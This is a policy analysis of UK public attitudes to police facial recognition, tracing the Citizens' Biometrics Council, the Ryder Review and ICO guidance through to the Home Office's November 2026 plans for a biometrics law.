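| Home Office: how acceptable is live facial recognition to locate suspects? | At least sometimes | 88% |
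| Home Office: do you support or oppose facial recognition in policing? | Support | 64% |
| Home Office: how acceptable is live facial recognition to locate suspects? | Always or usually | 59% |
| Institute: how concerned are you about facial recognition in policing? | Fairly or very | 39% |
| Home Office: how acceptable is live facial recognition to locate suspects? | Always | 24% |

Opinion is very unlikely to have swung from 91% to 24% in two months. People can think a technology is beneficial and still not want the police to use it on their street. The institute's question also covered every kind of police facial recognition, including retrospective searches, which are more popular than live cameras. Of the Home Office's respondents, 97% found retrospective searches at least sometimes acceptable.

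Someone who would allow live cameras only in a hunt for a murderer could answer "sometimes acceptable" and count towards the 88%, as could someone who would put them on every high street. The 88% therefore overstates firm support. When the Home Office asked the 306 people who had answered "never" about particular crimes, 54% accepted live facial recognition for murder, and only 30% still rejected it for every offence. Critics who quote the 8% as firm opponents would therefore also be overstating their case.

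Most respondents (64%) chose "usually" or "sometimes", and other answers suggest what conditions they might set. Most people accepted live facial recognition at airports (81%) and railway and bus stations (70%), but only 37% accepted it on residential streets. More people thought it always acceptable in high-crime areas (45%) than in low-crime areas (14%). Support varied even more with trust in the police. Among people who trusted them completely, 81% supported facial recognition in policing, compared with 30% of those who did not trust them at all.

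In the institute's 2024 survey, 91% of respondents thought police facial recognition beneficial and 39% were concerned about it, so at least 30% must have given both answers. By the same reasoning, at least 63% both saw a benefit in police facial recognition and said that laws would make them more comfortable with AI. The question about laws covered AI in general, so this does not prove that 63% want a facial recognition law. But it does show that the people who see a benefit in the technology and the people who want rules for AI are largely the same.

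The Home Office and the institute have both quoted the findings selectively. The Home Office's report cites the institute's 91% and the 70% from *Beyond Face Value* as signs of public support, but leaves out the 39% who were concerned and the majority who favoured restrictions in 2019. The institute's press release on its 2024 survey, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), leads with the demand for regulation. It gives the 39% and the higher figures for Black and Asian people, but not the 91%.

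The Home Office's published findings also contain nothing on whether people want a new law or an independent regulator, though they do indicate where the public would tolerate cameras.

### What other deliberations added

The 2022 survey report called for more deliberative research on how people weigh specific benefits against specific concerns. By June 2025, according to Parker, the institute had surveyed about 16,000 people and involved about 400 in deliberations and other in-depth studies.

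In one of these projects, citizens' jurors considered algorithms that would score people's risk from COVID-19. They concluded that technologies "should not create a two-tiered society" that discriminates against or disadvantages certain groups. Participants in another project discussed AI in genomics, which can estimate people's risk of disease from their DNA. They feared that these estimates would deepen existing inequalities and become a basis for unfair discrimination. Council members had raised a similar objection to biometric systems that work badly for disabled people.

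Discrimination comes up far less in the surveys. Only 20% of the Home Office's respondents picked possible bias as a concern about police facial recognition, and very few people in the institute's 2022 survey worried that the technology was discriminatory. This may be because most people do not think about who would bear a system's errors until they have time to discuss it, perhaps with someone who has been affected by one. But the institute organised all three deliberations and has a long-standing interest in inequality, so its choice of topics and evidence may also have made the issue more prominent. The agreement between the groups is still some evidence, but it would be stronger if the three deliberations had had unconnected organisers.

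Deliberations can also explain a survey result. In 2024 only 18% of the public had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits. *Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025) explored what AI and "public good" mean to people in different communities around the UK, and O'Keeffe believes it is the first study of how place and community affect expectations of AI. One participant said that AI was already in use "in a slightly underhand way that we don't always know about". If many people share this suspicion, low awareness is a risk for a government department, even if it looks like indifference, because people who find out later may conclude that the department was hiding something.

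The deliberations cannot show how many people share the participants' views. The Health Foundation's *The public’s views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026) combines a nationally representative poll with a deliberation held across the UK. Using both methods is better where there is money for them, especially if the organisers hold the deliberation first and then use the poll to test the conditions participants proposed.

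## From the Council to the Ryder Review and the 2026 plans for a law

While the Council met, a team of lawyers studied the law that its members wanted to change. In July 2019 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had called for an independent review of how the country uses and keeps biometric data. Ryder (2022), in *The Ryder Review*, writes that the government had not responded after six months, so the institute commissioned its own review in January 2020. Matthew Ryder, a former deputy mayor of London, led a team of four. He thanked the institute's staff for supporting the work "without ever seeking to direct it".

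The team read the legal, technical and social research and interviewed 24 people between September 2020 and February 2021, including regulators, police officers, campaigners and two Home Office ministers. Few companies engaged, so most of the findings concern the public sector, especially the police.

### A patchwork of laws

None of the witnesses thought the existing framework was fit for purpose. Several laws applied to biometrics, but each left a gap. The Human Rights Act protects privacy but generally binds only public authorities. Data protection law also covers companies, but its strongest safeguards cover only data used to identify someone. The Equality Act requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect different groups, without requiring any particular result. People could usually go to court only after someone had breached their rights.

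Oversight was no clearer, and police officers told the team they did not know whom to ask for advice. The Biometrics Commissioner's formal duties covered DNA and fingerprints but not faces, and the Surveillance Camera Commissioner had no power to inspect or enforce. The Home Office set up a board in 2018 to coordinate police use of facial recognition, but it last met in September 2019, and no witness mentioned it.

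Some witnesses, including ministers, wrongly believed that the Court of Appeal had found South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition lawful, and some of them would help to write any new law. Ryder attributes the mistake to confusion between two legal questions. The court accepted that the police had a common-law power to use the technology. But interference with privacy must also be "in accordance with law", which means that the rules must be clear enough to prevent arbitrary use, and the force failed that test.

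The Metropolitan Police's witness, Lindsey Chiswick, thought published guidance would be enough to fill the gap. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, issued detailed guidance in March 2022. Ryder objected that forces could choose whether to follow it, and most witnesses wanted legislation.

### The ten recommendations

The review recommends that:

1. Parliament pass a law on biometrics that applies to public and private bodies and is not tied to one technology.
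2. The law cover classifying people as well as identifying them.
3. Codes of practice set detailed rules for particular sectors or technologies.
4. The government publish a binding code on live facial recognition as soon as possible.
5. All public use of live facial recognition stop until the law and code are in place.
6. Existing duties under human rights, equality and data protection law continue.
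7. A national Biometrics Ethics Board advise on public-sector uses.
8. The board's advice be public, and any authority that rejects it publish its reasons before going ahead.
9. The government simplify oversight, fund it properly and give biometrics a specialist commissioner.
10. Researchers do more work on private-sector use.

The first recommendation was meant to prevent harm. Before testing a system on the public, an organisation would have to publish assessments of the system's effects on equality and privacy, check its accuracy, and show that using it was necessary and proportionate. A public body would also have to consult the ethics board.

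Most witnesses from policing wanted to decide what to refer to the board. Chiswick said that the police would want its insight anyway, so there was no need to compel them. The reviewers replied that a legal duty would then be no burden on the police. But they did not give the board a veto, so a force could reject its advice if it explained why. Ryder wanted stricter enforcement for the codes, like Scotland's, where the biometrics commissioner can issue a compliance notice and ignoring it is contempt of court.

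The halt would apply to shops as well as the police, and it would include pilots because the deployments the court found unlawful had been pilots. Ryder based it on the court's ruling and on the "numerous and varied voices" calling for a ban. The ruling is the better reason, although the court had not ordered a halt. Liberty and Big Brother Watch told the review they wanted a permanent ban. Ryder would not go that far, because the technology might be compatible with human rights under a proper legal framework.

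### How far the review used the Council

The institute had said that the Council's recommendations would feed into the review, but it also described the two inquiries as independent and parallel. The second description fits the review better. Ryder names the Council once, in a passage about public opinion, and calls its recommendations "thoughtful". None of the ten recommendations cites it. The reviewers had also finished their interviews by the time the Council reported in March 2021. (The institute later wrote that it had published the Council's work "alongside" the review, but the two came out 15 months apart.)

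At least four of Ryder's witnesses had also spoken to the Council: Chiswick, Ali Shah of the ICO, and the two former commissioners, Paul Wiles and Tony Porter. Some of the agreement between the Council and the Ryder Review may therefore come from hearing the same experts rather than from reaching the same answer separately.

Ryder also gave public opinion a limited role. Ministers had told the team that winning an election on a manifesto that mentioned biometrics was enough public endorsement. Ryder disagreed and thought a citizens' jury could provide better evidence, but insisted that lawmakers decide how to protect fundamental rights. The campaign group Liberty also saw "inherent dangers" in letting the public settle such complex questions, and a government advisory body on data ethics pointed out that a majority may be less affected than a minority.

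### What *Countermeasures* took from both

The Council's influence is easiest to see in *Countermeasures*, which the institute published with the review in June 2022. In January of that year, the institute showed a group of Council members its draft recommendations, asked whether it had represented the Council's own recommendations fairly, and used their comments to refine the draft.

Chang drew on Ryder for the finding that the law is fragmented, and on both inquiries for the demand for a strong independent regulator. The regulator, which could sit inside the ICO, would publish a register of public-sector uses, hear complaints and report to Parliament every year. It would also hold every biometric system to scientific standards of accuracy, reliability and validity. Systems used by public bodies, in public places or to make significant decisions about people would then need the regulator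 to approve them as proportionate before use.

This goes further than Ryder's ethics board because the regulator could refuse permission. It is closer to the licences Council members had asked for, and stronger than the summary of their views that the institute gave policymakers in 2021.

Chang gives an example of what such a test would add to consent. In October 2021, nine schools in North Ayrshire, Scotland, began using facial recognition to take payment for lunches. They asked families to opt in and 97% did, though some later said they were not sure what they had agreed to. Under Chang's proposal, however many families consented, the regulator would have asked beforehand whether a faster lunch queue justified collecting data about children's faces.

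*Countermeasures* also calls for a moratorium on identifying people against a database in public places, and on categorising them there or in public services. This is broader than Ryder's proposed halt on live facial recognition. Ryder considered a ban on categorising people by protected characteristics, such as race or sex, but found too little evidence to support one. Chang acknowledges that the Council did not call for sweeping bans, and that 65% of people in the institute's 2019 survey opposed banning the police from using facial recognition. The moratorium would be temporary, unlike a ban, and one of the Council's statements did oppose large-scale use before there were laws. But the extension to categorisation seems to reflect the institute's own judgement more than the conclusions of the Council or Ryder.

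### The government in 2022 and the ICO's guidance

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Urgent need for new laws governing biometric technologies* (2022) announced the two reports with support from Fraser Sampson, then Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. Sampson said the rules would have to be much clearer if the authorities were going to rely on the public's implied consent. The Conservatives had promised a "strict legal framework" for police technology in their 2019 manifesto but had not introduced one. In the same month as the announcement, the government proposed to abolish Sampson's office and divide its work among other regulators, but the office still exists.

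The ICO, which could issue guidance without waiting for Parliament, did more with the Council's work. In November 2022 it and the institute brought back 30 members for three online workshops totalling just over five hours. Each member received £130. ICO staff presented their plans for guidance on biometric data and asked whether these addressed the Council's recommendations.

Members thought the ICO had taken strong steps towards meeting their concerns, but many still wanted a new law. They asked whether the ICO had the powers and staff to stop unacceptable uses, and what it could do about a future use that was lawful but unethical. They also worried that meaningful consent would become harder to give as biometrics spread into everyday life. Some thought the technology could make services more accessible, while others feared it would shut out disabled people and those with few digital skills.

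Based on these discussions, the Ada Lovelace Institute advised the ICO to publish a version of the guidance for the general public, tell people when it takes enforcement action, and encourage organisations to offer an alternative to anyone who cannot or will not use biometrics.

The ICO published its draft guidance in August 2023. It said the workshops had "helped us in framing what the law expects organisations to do". This is direct evidence that the ICO listened, but the statement does not identify any resulting change. Such guidance explains existing law, so it could not provide the new law that members wanted.

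### The consultation and the plans of November 2026

The Home Office opened its consultation on a new law on 4 December 2025, three and a half years after Ryder reported. Its paper, *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), set a closing date of 12 February 2026 and promised a response within 12 weeks, but the government took almost nine months. The government had already decided that the new framework would bring oversight together in a new body, according to the Home Office's *Options assessment*, prepared for the consultation.

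Much of the argument was about what the law should cover. The law reform charity JUSTICE (2026) wanted it to apply to every public body engaged in law enforcement, including local councils and the tax and benefits authorities. Page, in *Two cameras, two rules*, criticised the Home Office for framing the reform around law enforcement and argued that police and private operators should meet consistent standards in public spaces. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) pointed out that facial recognition had spread through both police forces and private companies without any specific legislation.

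The government responded on 4 November 2026. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), it promised a statutory framework for law enforcement and other public bodies. One independent body would take over and expand the work of the existing overseers. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) gives more detail:

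- The new body could, in extreme cases, take a police force to court for an injunction to stop it using the technology.
- Law enforcement technologies would have to pass independent tests for bias by age, gender and race.
- The government would write a legal code of practice for the police in consultation with the new body, and a separate code for businesses that use facial recognition to tackle crime.
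- Police could use facial recognition only when they believed that wanted people could be present in an area.

The last rule may restrict the police very little. In a busy city centre, an officer could almost always believe that a wanted person *could* be present. The rule's effect will depend largely on how Parliament and the code define proportionate use.

The Home Office supported its case with a pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, which led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. Recorded crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras help police find suspects. The evidence that they reduce crime is weaker, because the announcement gives no figure for a similar area without cameras, where crime might also have fallen. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex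 offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Those arrests help the case for the technology, but critics can question whether the other 79 stops were proportionate.

William Webster, who now holds Sampson's former post, had asked for a "meaningful regulatory regime" in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026). On 17 November, in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster welcomed the plan, particularly the compliance powers and the code for businesses. But Webster also listed seven questions the plan left open, including how the law would define necessity and proportionality, which safeguards would be in the act and which only in the code, who would enforce the rules on businesses, and whether the new body would have enough money.

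The plan's scope is also uncertain. Webster understood that it would apply across public services, but EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) describes a law limited to law enforcement and some safeguarding uses in England and Wales. The government intends to legislate through a Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet introduced when Webster made the statement.

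Civil liberties groups had a more basic objection, which bias testing would not resolve. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reported that they called live facial recognition "intrusive" and "indiscriminate". Liberty had told Ryder that fixing the technology's errors would only lead to "the perfection of surveillance technology".

### Influence or agreement?

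The table compares the Council's statements with the review and the government's plans.

| | The Council | Ryder | Home Office, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | A biometrics law with real penalties | A law for public and private bodies, with binding codes | A law for police and other public bodies, with a code for police |
| Oversight | An independent body that issues licences, and an ethics committee | A specialist commissioner, and an ethics board without a veto | One independent body that can seek injunctions |
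| Private-sector use | Clear consent and no sharing of data between companies | Covered by the new law, with more research | A separate legal code |
| Consent | Required, with possible exceptions for health and national security | No separate recommendation; public approval cannot replace legal protection | No consent rule announced |
| Accuracy | Targets from 95% to 100%, and removal of racial bias | Accuracy and equality assessments before use | Independent testing for bias |
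| Pause | No large-scale use until laws are in place | Halt live facial recognition until the law and code are in place | None; £11 million to triple the number of camera vans |

All three want legislation, stronger oversight and action on bias. But this is poor evidence that the Council influenced the government, because others had asked for much the same before the Council first met in February 2020. In 2018, the Commons committee called for urgent action on the governance of biometrics. The ICO asked for a binding code on live facial recognition in October 2019, and the Conservative manifesto followed a month later. The Court of Appeal then gave ministers a legal reason to act. Some police officers and techUK also wanted clearer law.

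In the introduction to its response, the Home Office says that besides the consultation replies it considered its own survey, meetings with campaigners, academics, police and regulators, and a public dialogue with under-represented groups, which it published at the same time. It doesn't mention the Council or the Ryder Review there. Their arguments may still have reached officials through the ICO or the campaigners, but the introduction contains no evidence of this.

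The Council's influence would be easier to detect in its more distinctive ideas, such as licences, a "Biometrics Officer" in every company and penalties larger than the profit from selling data. The Home Office announced none of these measures, and the government is paying for more camera vans before Parliament has passed the law that members wanted in place first.
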